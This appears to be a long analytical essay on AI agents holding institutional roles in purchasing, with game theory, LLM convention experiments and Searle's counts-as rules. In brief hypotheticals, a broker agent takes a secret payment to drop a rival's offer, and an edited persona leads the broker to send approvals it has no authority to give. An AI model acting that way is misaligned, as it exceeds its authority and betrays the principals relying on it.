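# Multi-agent AI systems in institutional roles: models, expectations, coordination and accountability

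## AI agents as buyers, brokers and reviewers

Companies and consumers have begun to use AI agents to compare offers, negotiate prices, place orders, and check documents and code. When agents acting for different people or firms deal with one another, they take on familiar commercial roles, such as buyer, seller, broker and reviewer. These roles carried duties and authority long before software could fill them, so the subject belongs to economics, law and the philosophy of institutions as well as computer science.

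### Agents, principals, roles and institutions

An *agent* here is an AI system that takes actions over several steps, such as sending offers or placing orders, without anyone approving each step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how agents are usually built. A large language model plans a step, and software around the model, called the harness, turns the resulting text into an action, such as a message or a payment. The harness then feeds the outcome back to the model, which plans the next step. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop. The harness may also require a person's approval at certain points before the loop continues, so some agents are more autonomous than others. Each running copy is a separate agent, so a firm that starts the same program twice has two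 agents with separate contexts, though any flaw in the program is present in both. Reid and colleagues stress that words like "plan" and "negotiate" describe patterns of output and do not imply human-like intention.

The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Economists have long studied what goes wrong when a principal cannot spell out everything it wants, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) applies this problem to software that shops for people. Just as no contract covers every contingency, no shopper can specify in advance what they would choose from every possible range of goods. The instruction "Buy 20 laptops for at most $20,000" leaves open the warranty, the keyboard layout and whether a week's delay is worth a $500 saving. The agent will settle these details itself, and may not choose what the principal would have chosen.

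An *institution* is a lasting system of roles and rules that determines who may do what and what effects their actions have. Stock exchanges and firms' purchasing departments are examples. A *role* is a position in an institution, with its duties, permissions and powers, that different agents can occupy. The *occupant* is the agent or person currently holding it. A firm may transfer the approval of orders from an employee to an AI agent and later change the agent's underlying model, but orders already approved stay approved. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) formalizes this separation of role and occupant in a scheme that records an institution's positions, rights, duties and procedures separately from the agents that run it.

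A role's duties are what its occupant must do, and its permissions are what the occupant may do without breaking a rule. A power is the standing to change an *institutional fact*, a fact that holds because of an institution's rules, such as an order being approved or a debt being owed. An occupant can have a power without having permission to use it. For example, if a firm instructs its buyer to use only one supplier this month and the buyer orders from another, the buyer has broken an instruction, but the firm may still owe the second supplier the price.

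Power also differs from technical ability. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an owner who leaves goods with a broker to sell. In the paper's deliberately simplified version of the law, the broker's authority ends on bankruptcy, but the goods are still in the shop and the broker can still sell them to a customer. The reverse happens after an ordinary sale, when the broker still has the authority to sell but has no goods left. The same mismatches can arise with software agents, since an agent may have a working login without the authority to act, or full authority without the login.

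### A purchase of twenty laptops

A small transaction illustrates these distinctions. A firm wants 20 laptops, and its buyer agent may spend up to $20,000 on them. A broker agent, run by an independent brokerage, collects offers from two seller agents, each acting for a different supplier. Under the firm's rules, a reviewer agent must approve any order above $5,000. One seller agent offers all 20 laptops for $18,000. The buyer agent may select this offer because it is within budget, but the order takes effect only if the reviewer agent approves it.

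| Role | Principal | Duties | Permissions | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | The firm | Find 20 laptops that meet the specification; send any order above $5,000 for review | Request offers, compare them, bargain | Place orders that bind the firm, up to $20,000 in total; above $5,000 only with approval |
| Broker | The brokerage | Pass on every offer, complete and unaltered | Contact sellers, share the specification with them | None over the order: it can bind neither the firm nor a supplier |
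| Seller (two agents) | Its own supplier | Offer only what the supplier can deliver | Set a price within the supplier's limits | Make an offer that binds the supplier if the buyer validly accepts |
| Reviewer | The firm, through its finance department | Check the order against budget, specification and the buyer's authority | Read the offers and the budget; ask questions | Approve or refuse an order |

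This example leaves the broker without power, but the broker in Marino and colleagues' consignment case can sell on the owner's behalf, as many human brokers can. The reviewer's position follows separation of duties, an older principle under which nobody may both initiate and approve a consequential action. Reid and colleagues count it among the practices that organisations can extend from people to agents, but warn that copies of one program can repeat the same flaw. A buyer and a reviewer that run on the same model may therefore still miss the same mistake, even though they formally satisfy the principle.

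The buying firm controls only two of the five agents, its buyer and its reviewer, which it can retrain, restrict or switch off. For the broker and the sellers, it must rely on contracts or on the rules of a shared marketplace. Reid and colleagues treat this limit on a firm's direct control as the main variable in governing such systems.

### Roles and personas

Developers often begin a model's instructions with a persona, such as "You are an experienced purchasing manager." A persona can change the model's text, including its tone, its priorities and perhaps how hard it bargains, but it does not change anyone's obligations. If someone added "You are the finance director" to the broker's instructions, the broker might well start sending messages that approve the $18,000 order. The order would remain unapproved, because the firm's rules assign approval to the reviewer's role, which the broker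 does not hold. If someone removed every job title from the reviewer's instructions, the reviewer might do its work worse, but its approval would have the same effect as before, as long as the firm had assigned it the role.

Anyone with access to the instructions can edit a persona, but changing a role or its occupant requires an act that the institution recognises, such as a decision by the finance department, entered in its records. A sensible firm will also describe the role in the instructions, since an agent can hardly carry out duties that appear nowhere in its input. But the description doesn't itself authorise the agent, so a seller agent that receives the message "I am authorised to buy for this firm" needs some way of checking the claim.

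### Where agents hold such roles in 2026

Payment companies are now building those checks, mostly in trials. In June 2026 Mastercard introduced a product that lets a business issue credentials to its agents and set permitted purchases and spending limits, which the system enforces at the moment of payment. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a completed pilot in Singapore in which an agent bought digital services within such limits. It also reports a single live consumer purchase, a cup of coffee. The Paypers' *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments* describes another live pilot, in which agents pay supplier invoices that the buyer has already approved. These trials involve real money, but the volumes are small. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*, Mastercard's chief executive said on the company's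 earnings call for the third quarter of 2026 that the market was in its "early days", with numbers rising weekly but not yet significant.

Business procurement has gone further. Since 6 May 2026, customers' own software has been able to accept offers and update purchase orders on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's store for business software (AWS, 2026). In November, Shao (2026) reported in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* that companies could give agents a budget and rules for choosing what to buy. The rules can name permitted product categories and send certain purchases to a person for approval, according to UA.News' *Amazon launches AI agents for business software procurement*. These controls resemble the buyer's $20,000 limit and the $5,000 threshold, except that the reviewer is human. It is unclear how often agents buy without a person's approval. The company's own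 presenter described a process well short of autonomous buying, with automated risk and compliance checks and "a human confirming purchases", according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Migration Tools, Partner Training at AWS Keynote*.

Some vendors already claim routine use. Vertice (2026), which sells a negotiation agent for software contracts, reported more than 4,000 live negotiations as of September. Customers can let the agent run from start to finish or review each round. A Russian case is closer to the laptop purchase. In CNews' *«Сбер2B» запустил ИИ-агента для закупок* (2026), a manager at the procurement company Sber2B describes a project in which an agent checked five suppliers, requested and compared their offers, and recommended a winner before a human purchasing manager answered a couple of questions and gave approval. Both companies have a product to promote, so their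 accounts are better evidence that such deployments exist than that they deliver the claimed savings.

AI agents are most established in document and code work. In consultations with industry up to mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found coding assistants in everyday use, along with agents that turn submitted documents into structured data. Firms favoured tasks where a person could review the output or, for code, a program could verify it. People tend to make the final judgement. MarketBeat reports that at DataFlow, a company that verifies professional credentials, four agents help with checks and reporting while human reviewers decide. Reid and colleagues also found that organisations rarely connected agents to one another deliberately. Each part of the laptop purchase therefore has a counterpart in practice, but in mid-2026 it was still unusual for agents to hold every role in a chain, including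 the reviewer's.

### Three uses of a description

People use descriptions of a multi-agent system for different purposes, and a description that is excellent for one can be useless for another. A supplier may want to predict what the agents will do. An economist may want to explain why a pattern of behavior lasts. An auditor or a judge has to decide whether an act was valid and who owes what.

Take prediction. Will the buyer choose the $18,000 offer, and will the reviewer let it through? The useful facts include the model each agent runs on, its instructions (persona included), the information that reaches it and its record in similar cases. Gurney and Morstatter write the dependence as

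B = Run(L, C, Π, ξ),

where B is the behaviour that results, L the institution, C the capacities of the agents and their environment, Π the occupants' objectives, beliefs and decision rules, and ξ whatever chance contributes. With L fixed, a new model in the buyer's role changes Π and may change B, so the rule book alone will not forecast the purchase. Nor will a study of each model in isolation, since, as *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues, collective results depend also on the institutions that govern how agents interact.

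To explain why a pattern lasts, we have to identify what would happen to a party that stopped following it. Suppose that for a year, through three changes of the buyer's model, every order above $5,000 has gone to the reviewer. That record is enough to predict where the next such order will go, but not to explain why. Perhaps suppliers refuse to ship without an approval number because the firm has declined to pay for unapproved orders in the past, so a buyer that skips review gets no laptops. Or perhaps the purchasing software rejects unapproved orders. Both explanations fit the year's records equally well. But if the firm moves to suppliers that never ask for an approval number, the pattern may collapse in the first case and will continue in the second.

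Validity is a separate matter. Suppose the buyer sends the $18,000 order without review and the supplier ships the laptops. Whether the firm owes $18,000 or may send the laptops back depends on which acts the rules treat as approval, who had the power to perform them, and what protection the rules give a supplier who relied on appearances. Knowing that the buyer was 95% likely to do this, or that firms in this position usually pay, does not settle the question. (Who finally bears the loss is a question of liability, which has its own body of law.) In a second firm, identical except that review begins at $25,000, the same messages, delivery and payment could occur at the same times, but the order would need no approval, while the first firm's order lacked an approval that its rules required.

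Gurney and Morstatter built a simulation around this kind of contrast. Sixteen route-planning providers, and an exact copy of each provider's planning program, serve eight customers. The customers post 64 prepaid tasks, which compete for four slots of computing capacity. The simulation runs three times under different rules. In one version, each copy is a new supplier that owes the work and collects the payment. In another, copying creates no new participant. A temporary executor with no account does the work, and the owner who licensed the program collects the payment. In the third, each copy is a successor to the original provider. The whole lineage shares the duty to perform, and the member that does the work collects the payment and fulfills the duty for all.

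Task assignments, routes, outcomes and completion times were identical in all three runs, but the institutional facts differed. There were 40 economic participants under the rules for new suppliers and for successors, but only 24 under the licensing rules, plus 64 short-lived executors that never held an account. No one could have worked out whom to pay from a log of the technical events alone, even a perfect one.

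Gurney and Morstatter wrote the rules to differ in this respect, and no dispute over a failed shared duty arose because every task succeeded. The result shows only that the same conduct can go with different debts. It doesn't show how often the difference matters in real markets or which rules work better. The technical log also leaves out what the participants believe about one another, including who they expect will be paid and who they think should be. A defender of purely behavioural description could reply that the log recorded too little, and that adding those beliefs would recover the missing facts.

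## Describing an institution by what its participants expect

Gurney and Morstatter's technical log was not enough to determine whom to pay. Many economists and some philosophers hold that such a log would fully describe the institution if it also recorded what every participant believed: whom each expected the customers to pay, whom each thought the others expected them to pay, and how each would react if the money went elsewhere. They hold this because they take an institution to be a stable pattern of mutual expectations. On this view, the reviewer has authority over the laptop order because the suppliers expect the firm not to pay for unapproved orders, and the buyer expects the suppliers not to ship them.

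Much of the view's appeal comes from rules that exist only on paper. Hindriks and Guala, in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, mention a French law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers. Ten ministers proposed to repeal it in 2010, long after anyone had tried to apply it. They also describe a speed limit of 65 mph on roads where many people drive at up to 75. If the police fine only the drivers who go well over the limit, and drivers know this, each side's conduct gives the other a reason to carry on as before. In both cases, someone who knew only the written law would be wrong about how people behave. The same could happen to the firm's $5,000 threshold. If suppliers shipped every order up to $6,000 without an approval number and the firm always paid, a new supplier would learn more from that practice than from the firm's written rules.

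### Conventions and norms

The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic account of such habits in *Convention* (1969). He started from coordination problems with several solutions that suit everyone about equally well, such as driving on the left or the right. A regularity is a convention in a group if the members conform to it, expect the others to conform, and prefer to conform as long as the others do. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

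Suppose the broker and both sellers write delivery dates with the day first. Putting the month first would work just as well if all three did it, but a seller that switched alone would write 03/04 for 4 March, and the broker would pass it on as 3 April. Each keeps to the habit because it expects the others to. Nobody needs to have agreed on the format or to punish those who depart from it. Game theorists call this pattern a Nash equilibrium, in which each party's action is the best available to it, given what the others do.

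Interests often conflict more than this. A broker with a duty to pass on every offer could take a secret payment from one seller to withhold another's. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains why people in such situations sometimes follow a rule that goes against their self-interest. In her account, a rule is a social norm if enough people know of it and would prefer to follow it provided they hold two expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough others follow the rule. The normative expectation is that enough others expect them to follow it and, in some cases, may punish them if they don't. A norm can therefore exist without anyone following it, if people are ready to comply but doubt that others will.

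One of these expectations can change without the other. A broker might learn that half the brokers in the market sell preferential treatment, while all their clients still condemn it. The broker keeps its normative expectation but loses its empirical one, and it may start dropping offers too. Reminding it of its duties would address the normative expectation, which hasn't changed. For an AI agent, "preferring to comply" can simply describe how its choices depend on its information. A developer could test for this preference by changing what the broker reads about other brokers and counting the offers it passes on.

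### Two buyers and one last lot

A small game shows how expectations can affect what agents do without any authority behind them. A supplier has one lot of 20 laptops left, and the buyer agents of two firms both want it. Each must either claim the lot or yield, without seeing the other's choice. If both claim, the supplier cancels both orders and charges each firm a fee. If only one claims, it gets the lot and the other gets first place in the queue for the next delivery. If both yield, the supplier sells the lot elsewhere. Each cell in the table lists the first buyer's payoff, then the second buyer's.

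| | Second buyer claims | Second buyer yields |
|---|---|---|
| **First buyer claims** | −2, −2 | 3, 1 |
| **First buyer yields** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

In two equilibria, one buyer claims for certain and the other yields. Neither helps much, because the buyers are in identical positions and cannot work out from the table which of them should yield.

They could each choose at random. Let q be the probability that the other buyer claims. Then the expected payoffs are

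claiming: −2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 5q

yielding: 1q + 0(1 − q) = q.

A buyer has reason to randomise only if both options have the same expected payoff, so 3 − 5q = q, which gives q = 1/2. The positions are symmetric, so in this mixed equilibrium each buyer claims half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. This payoff is low because the buyers clash in a quarter of cases and both hold back in another quarter.

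The broker could instead toss a fair coin and publicly name one buyer as the claimant. The named buyer expects the other to yield, so it gets 3 by claiming and would get 0 by yielding. The other expects the named buyer to claim, so it gets 1 by yielding and would get −2 by claiming. Both therefore do best by obeying. Each buyer has an even chance of being named, so its expected payoff is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, four times what it could expect from choosing at random. This is a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept due to the mathematician Robert Aumann, in which each party does best by following a shared signal, provided the others follow it too.

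Whether a buyer does better by following the broker's signal depends on the probability p that it assigns to the other buyer following it. The named buyer expects 3p − 2(1 − p) from claiming and 1 − p from yielding, so claiming is better when p is above 1/2. The other buyer expects p from yielding and 3 − 5p from claiming, so yielding is better above the same threshold. Below it, each buyer does better by doing the opposite of what the broker announced.

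This calculation doesn't give the broker a right to allocate laptops, and in the running example the broker can't bind a firm or a supplier. A stable arrangement can also be quite unjust, because the coin doesn't have to be fair. If the coin favoured the first buyer nine times in ten, the first would expect 2.8 and the second 1.2, and the second would still do better to obey.

The signal need not come from a broker either. Hindriks and Guala analyse a similar game about the use of land, in which the signal is who arrived first. In their version, random choice gives each player an average of 1, while the rule of first occupation gives each an average of 1.5 if both are equally likely to arrive first. For the laptops, the time the supplier received each request could serve as the signal.

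### Rules in equilibrium

Some animals coordinate in this way too. When a male speckled wood butterfly enters a patch of sunlight that another male already holds, the two fight briefly and the intruder nearly always leaves. Biologists interpret this as a correlated equilibrium in which prior occupation is the signal. Hindriks and Guala don't count this pattern as an institution, because the butterflies cannot adopt a different signal. People can change signals because they represent their own patterns in words or other symbols, so they can teach them, argue about them and replace them.

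This leads to their definition of institutions as *rules in equilibrium*. An institution requires a coordination problem with more than one solution. The participants must make their actions depend on a shared signal, and they must be able to state the resulting pattern as a rule. Mutual betrayal in the prisoner's dilemma does not meet the first condition, because each player does best by betraying whatever the other does, and so needs no expectation about the other.

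In the laptop game, the rule is "claim if the broker names you, otherwise yield". An observer can use it to summarise what the buyers do, and a buyer can use it to decide what to do next. "Claim if your request arrived first" would also be an equilibrium. The firms could switch rules by announcing the change, as long as each believed the other had received the announcement.

The economist Masahiko Aoki put more weight on belief. Hindriks and Guala quote his 2007 definition of an institution as a self-sustaining pattern of interaction that is represented by rules everyone knows and exists in "agents' shared beliefs about the ways the game is to be played". In a later commentary on their article, *Why is the equilibrium notion essential for a unified institutional theory?* (2015), Aoki describes institutions as linguistic representations that summarise how people already play and make the players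 aware of this summary. On this account, a rule book helps newcomers learn the existing practice. A new buyer agent that reads "orders above $5,000 go to the reviewer" doesn't have to work that out from a year of orders.

The case for describing an institution by its participants' expectations is strong. Expectations explain why the trouser law had no effect, how a broker without any power can settle who gets the laptops, and how a role survives a change of occupant. Suppliers, for example, expect certain things of whoever reviews the firm's orders, and those expectations stay the same when the firm replaces the model in that position. Hindriks and Guala argue that even a counts-as rule, such as "this signature counts as approval", is a set of ordinary rules of conduct under a convenient name, though other philosophers dispute this.

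### Expectations about expectations

Game theory usually starts with players who know the game and its payoffs. The sociologists Talcott Parsons and Niklas Luhmann asked how two parties reach that point. They started from a problem called *double contingency*, which Vanderstraeten's *Parsons, Luhmann and the Theorem of Double Contingency* explains as a circle. Each party could act in various ways, and both know this, so neither can commit itself until the other has. Parsons thought that a shared culture breaks the circle. But a shared culture is itself a kind of social order, so his answer assumes part of what it has to explain. Luhmann thought that the parties break the circle over time. One makes a tentative move, perhaps a glance or a gesture, and the other's response narrows what can sensibly follow. After enough such exchanges, each can form expectations from their shared history.

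Some of these are expectations about expectations. A seller must predict both what the buyer will do and what the buyer expects of it, since the buyer will act on that expectation. *Expectation-driven interaction* (Barber, Blanchard and colleagues, 2006) notes that in Luhmann's theory such expectations can attach to a person or, more abstractly, to a role. A supplier that has never dealt with a particular reviewer can still expect that reviewer to check the budget and to know that suppliers expect this.

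Dittrich, Kron and Banzhaf (2003), in *On the Scalability of Social Order*, turned the theory into a computer model. Two agents take turns to hold up a sign with a number on it. The numbers mean nothing and there are no payoffs. Each agent keeps one memory of how it has answered the other's signs and another of how the other has answered its own. From the first it estimates which sign the other now expects. From the second it estimates, for each sign it might show, how predictable the reply would be. It then gives each possible sign i the value

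v(i) = (1 − α) · E(i) + α · C(i) + a small constant,

where E is how strongly the other seems to expect the sign, C is the predictability of the reply, and α sets the balance between them. Signs with higher values are more likely to come up. With two possible signs and equal weights, a single exchange is enough to raise the first agent's probability of repeating itself from 50% to about 59%.

Pairs of agents settled into order under a wide range of settings. In one run with 64 possible signs, each agent was using only four after about 400 steps. At step 1,950, one agent happened to show an unusual sign. The other had no basis for choosing a response and picked one almost at random, which disrupted the first agent's choices in turn. A new pattern took about 250 steps to form.

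Larger groups usually failed to develop any order. Agents that used their own past behaviour to guess what others expected of them guessed wrong, because most of the agents they met had never seen that behaviour. Learning from how others had reacted to them helped, but only in groups of fewer than about ten. Group size stopped affecting order when three randomly chosen observers watched each exchange and learned from it, but only if the agents cared about meeting expectations and ignored predictability. For the laptop market, the model suggests that expectations formed between one buyer and one seller may not spread unless others can see how the two dealt with each other. The model cannot be used to estimate how visible real dealings would have to be for expectations to spread.

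Barber and colleagues gave each agent a third memory, a general disposition that applies to every partner and stays fixed during an exchange. The agents weigh this disposition, their partner's apparent expectations and the uncertainty of the reply. When the weight on uncertainty moves from negative to positive, agents switch from avoiding unpredictable replies to seeking them, and exchanges turn quite suddenly from orderly to disorderly. The outcome therefore depends on the agents' dispositions and their weighting of uncertainty as well as on their mutual expectations.

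Both models define order as predictability, so they can show how repeated contact alone might produce a pattern of expectations. Neither simulation tests whether real agents form expectations this way.

### Deontic value

People often follow a rule without thinking about anyone's expectations. A pedestrian who waits at a red light on an empty road at four in the morning probably hasn't reasoned about what other people think she thinks. *Regimes of Expectations* (Constant et al., 2019) explains such cases with a quantity called *deontic value*.

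This way of describing institutions uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience that models an agent as having expectations about the world and acting to fulfil them and reduce its uncertainty. The agent compares policies, which are possible sequences of actions. A policy scores well if it would yield useful information (epistemic value) or bring about what the agent prefers to observe (pragmatic value). It can also have deontic value if it matches what "one should do" in the situation, which the model treats as the action a typical member of the community would most likely take.

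The agent first observes a cue, such as the red light. It then infers directly from the cue which policy people like itself follow when they see it, without first estimating whether a car is coming. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every policy, the formula is

ln P(π | o) = ln P(o | π) + ln P(π),

where π is a policy and o is the cue. The last term reflects the policy's epistemic and pragmatic value. The term before it measures how strongly the cue goes with that policy in the community. Finally the agent chooses, with a preference for the policies that now look most probable.

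Suppose the buyer agent worked like this and had found a good offer for $18,000. Based on its own assessment, it would order at once with probability 0.6 and ask for review with probability 0.4. Then it sees an "approval required" flag. In its experience, the flag is present in 90% of cases where buyers ask for review and 10% of cases where they order directly. The weights become 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for review and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for ordering, so the probability of asking for review rises to 0.36/0.42, or about 86%. The buyer has not considered what the reviewer might do, because the flag already reflects the behaviour of many earlier buyers.

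What people do also shapes what they expect. Each time people stop at a red light, the light becomes a slightly better guide to what people do there. The model represents this with a running count for each cue, and once the count is high, a few exceptions hardly change it. This would help explain why some rules outlast the people who first had reasons to follow them.

*Regimes of Expectations* describes the model as "purely theoretical" and leaves later experiments to test whether such cues cause conformity. The model also merges what people expect others to do with what they believe others expect of them, which Bicchieri treats separately. If most buyers began to ignore the approval flag, the formula would eventually imply that buyers should ignore it, even if every one of them still believed that the firm expected them to ask.

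### Conventions among language models

Experiments with groups of language models provide more direct evidence. The best known is *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in which agents play the naming game. Two agents, paired at random, each choose a word from a list. They receive a reward if the words match and a penalty if they don't, and then new pairs form. No agent has an incentive to bring the whole group to agreement.

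The groups reached agreement anyway. Some words became the convention more often than others even when single agents had no initial preference between them, an effect Ashery and colleagues call collective bias. According to *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, a group could settle on a word that its members were individually unlikely to choose. If so, testing each agent alone would not have been enough to predict the convention. A small minority of agents that always used a different word could also overturn an established convention.

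Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that this shows conventions emerging, because the results would look the same if the models were drawing on their training data. They also object that after a match, both agents' lists are cut to the word that matched, which makes another match on that word more likely whatever the model. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answer that this step is standard in the naming game, in experiments with people as well as machines, and that they wanted to see how language models behave in that established setting.

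Barrie and Törnberg have a point about agreement itself, since very simple programs can also reach it. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes one version, in which a speaker picks a word from its list. If the hearer knows the word, both delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it. Repeating this is enough to produce a common word without a language model. Agreement alone therefore reveals little about a group's members. Which word they choose, and how hard it is to displace, are more informative.

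Later work suggests that many models agree before they have learned anything about each other. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) ran the game with 24 agents and ten possible names. Six models had a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. The full record survives for five of them, and in all five the agents matched in each of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. By chance, one in ten interactions would have matched. Qwen2.5-7B took 14 to 24 times as long and reached a convention in only two of three attempts.

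The same benchmark tested how large a committed minority had to be to replace the convention. People tend to give way at about 25%. In a run with one of the models, six committed agents out of 24 changed the whole group's choice within 162 interactions. Results varied widely between models, however:

| Share of committed agents needed | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2 |
| 30% or more | 5 |
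| Convention survived every share tested | 2 |
| No convention formed | 2 |

The agents matched on the first name from the outset. This is coordination, but not the kind Luhmann described, because no history had built up. The order of the list seems to have served as the shared signal, and similar training led the agents to respond to it in the same way. This works well when everyone should do the same thing. In the game over the last lot, however, one buyer must claim and the other must yield. Two copies of a model with the same fixed habit would either both claim and lose 2 each, or both yield and get nothing. They would need a signal that assigns them different roles, such as the broker's coin.

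Chance can also decide which convention a group adopts. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) examines whether agreement among models reflects reasoning, a shared bias or random sampling. It reports a naming game in which 24 copies of GPT-4o chose among three names without rewards or a correct answer, and a group without a clear favourite agreed on one. In its analysis, agents that adapt more strongly to each other reach agreement faster, but the result depends less on a weak initial bias and more on random drift. A market of highly responsive agents might therefore settle quickly on a practice that nobody had a reason to choose.

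A description in terms of past interactions can predict behaviour in these games very well. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) replaced four language models with tables that give the probability of each of two words for every state of an agent's recent memory. Groups of these simplified agents behaved much like groups of the original models. This is fair evidence for the expectations view, but the game used only two words, and real purchases involve far more varied messages.

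### Whether expectations can change a persona

So far, expectations have affected what an agent does but not its character. Role theory, a body of work in social psychology and sociology, suggests that they could change its character too. Role theorists study how people behave as parents, colleagues or teachers. They use "role" more loosely than the institutional sense, to include informal roles such as the office joker. Other people's expectations help keep someone in such a role. If a negotiator known for hard bargaining suddenly makes a generous offer, the other side may be suspicious, and the negotiator may do better to return to bargaining hard. In game-theoretic terms, playing the expected role is often the best reply.

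Language models learn from human writing and can take on many personas, and the text in front of them affects which one appears. When agents work together for a long time, more and more of that text comes from other agents. If the sellers keep addressing the broker as a ruthless dealmaker, its answers may begin to fit that description, even though its instructions describe it as impartial. A persona that developers tested in isolation might therefore not last in a group. Developers could clear the agent's memory regularly or steer it back to its original persona, but that would also remove useful adaptation to the team.

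Each step of this argument is plausible, but the evidence covers only part of it. The closest experiment is in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in Large Language Model-Based Communities* (2024). Ten copies of one model, with no assigned personality or initial memories, moved around a two-dimensional space and exchanged messages for 100 steps. By the end, their memories, messages and behaviour differed. How often each copy chose the rare command to stay in place depended on the clusters it had been part of.

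This supports the claim that interaction can make identical agents different. It doesn't show that the agents became what the others expected, because the experiment did not vary those expectations. Each agent's memory also fed back into its instructions, so different surroundings could have produced different behaviour even if expectations had no effect. A better test would give two copies of a broker the same task and the same offers, tell the sellers that one is scrupulous and the other will bend the rules, and compare how the two treat later offers. The comparison would have to be repeated with new sellers who had been told nothing, to find out whether the brokers' personas had changed or they were only responding to how the first sellers spoke to them.

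## What a description by expectations leaves out

If the participants' expectations determine every institutional fact, then two situations with the same expectations must also have the same institutional facts. One pair with the same expectations but different institutional facts would refute the claim. Gurney and Morstatter's three identical logs cannot provide such a pair because they contain no record of beliefs, but the laptop purchase can.

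### An approval after noon

Suppose the buying firm keeps a register of who holds which role. Under the firm's rules, an approval is valid only if the register lists the sender as reviewer when the approval is sent. A withdrawal of authority takes effect as soon as someone enters it in the register, even if no one else knows. At noon on the day of the laptop order, a finance employee withdraws the reviewer agent's authority without telling any of the agents. The reviewer's login still works, and the purchasing software doesn't check the register.

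In one version of that day, the reviewer approves the $18,000 order at 11:55. In another, it runs the same checks and sends the same message at 12:05. In both versions, all five agents treat the reviewer as authorised and expect the others to do so, the buyer places the order, and the supplier ships the laptops. Yet the order is approved only in the first version.

The comparison does not depend on the ten-minute difference in beliefs that arises because the agents can read a clock. Suppose the reviewer approves at 12:05 in both versions, but the employee makes the entry in one and forgets it in the other. Every agent receives the same information in both versions, but the approval is valid only if the employee forgot.

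This conclusion follows from the firm's rules. Another firm might have a rule that a withdrawal takes effect only once the reviewer has received notice. The approval at 12:05 would then be valid, even though the register entry and the agents' beliefs were the same. Other rules might protect a supplier that relied on an invalid approval, but they would not make the approval valid.

Formal models can represent such a withdrawal without including beliefs. Marino and colleagues describe the state of an institution as the set of powers and duties currently in force, each attached to an agent, and an event can switch any of them off. In the experiments of *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), a ledger accepts or refuses each act according to the state of a simulated world, whatever the acting agent believes, and gives a machine-readable reason for each refusal. If the firm's software worked like this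 ledger, the reviewer would learn at 12:05 that it had lost its authority. The noon case therefore depends on a gap between the register and the software that carries out orders, which a careful firm would close. The agents would then learn of changes to the register sooner, but the register would still determine which approvals were valid.

### Counts-as rules and status functions

The philosopher John Searle argued that institutions consist of rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". In football, for example, putting the ball in the net counts as scoring a goal. In the firm's purchasing, a certain message from the listed reviewer counts as approval of an order. Searle calls these rules *constitutive* because they make new kinds of action possible. Nobody could score a goal before football existed. *Regulative* rules, such as "drive on the right", govern things that people could do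 without the rules.

The Y in the formula stands for a status, which comes with a function. In *Status functions and institutional facts*, Searle (2015) contrasts a knife, which cuts because of its physical structure, with a twenty-dollar bill, which works as money only because people collectively accept it as money. He calls the bill's function a *status function*. He holds that all status functions carry *deontic powers*, his term for rights, duties, permissions, authorisations and the like.

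Approving an order fits this description. It gives the supplier a claim to the price and the firm a duty to pay. Searle adds that such duties give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want. If the firm finds cheaper laptops the next morning, it may no longer want the order, but it still has a reason to pay.

Searle's collective acceptance resembles shared expectation, but people can accept a rule rather than each case, so the noon case need not be a problem for him. Hindriks and Guala mention that squirrel pelts were money in medieval Finland. If a trader had paid with dyed rabbit fur that everyone present took for squirrel, they would all have accepted it as money, but the seller would not have received any money, because the rule they accepted was about squirrel pelts. The agents make the same kind of mistake at 12:05, when they accept the message as an approval under a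 rule it doesn't satisfy.

### Deriving counts-as rules from ordinary rules

Hindriks and Guala deny that counts-as rules are fundamental, and derive them from ordinary "if X, do Y" rules by inserting a name in the middle. They start from their game about land:

1. Each player has a strategy: use the land if you occupied it first, and leave it alone if the other player did. The two strategies form a correlated equilibrium.
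2. One rule summarises both: if you are the first to occupy a piece of land, you have the right to its exclusive use.
3. A new word, "property\*", splits this rule in two. (The asterisk marks an institution much simpler than real property.) The *base rule* gives the condition for the status: if a person first occupies a piece of land, it is her property\*. The *status rule* gives the consequence: if land is someone's property\*, she has the right to use it.
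4. Together the two rules have Searle's form. First occupation counts as property\*, and the status rule spells out what that involves.
5. The process also runs backwards. Deleting "property\*" and joining what remains gives the rule in step 2 again.

They support the last three steps with two tests for a definition, taken from the logician Nuel Belnap. People must be able to replace the new word everywhere with words they already understood, and adding the word must not let them draw any conclusion in the old vocabulary that they couldn't draw before. "Property\*" passes both tests, and people who follow the base and status rules behave exactly like those who follow the original rule.

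The same steps apply to the firm's approval rule. The original might be "if the listed reviewer marks an order above $5,000 as checked, the firm must pay for it on delivery". The base rule is then "if the listed reviewer marks such an order as checked, it is approved", and the status rule is "if such an order is approved, the firm must pay for it on delivery". Combining the two rules and removing the word "approved" restores the original.

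Hindriks and Guala say we have a word like "property" because it saves effort when many rules attach to one status. An owner can typically use a thing, keep what it yields and transfer it, and "property" covers all of this. Driving on the left has no such name because it involves little more than a single rule.

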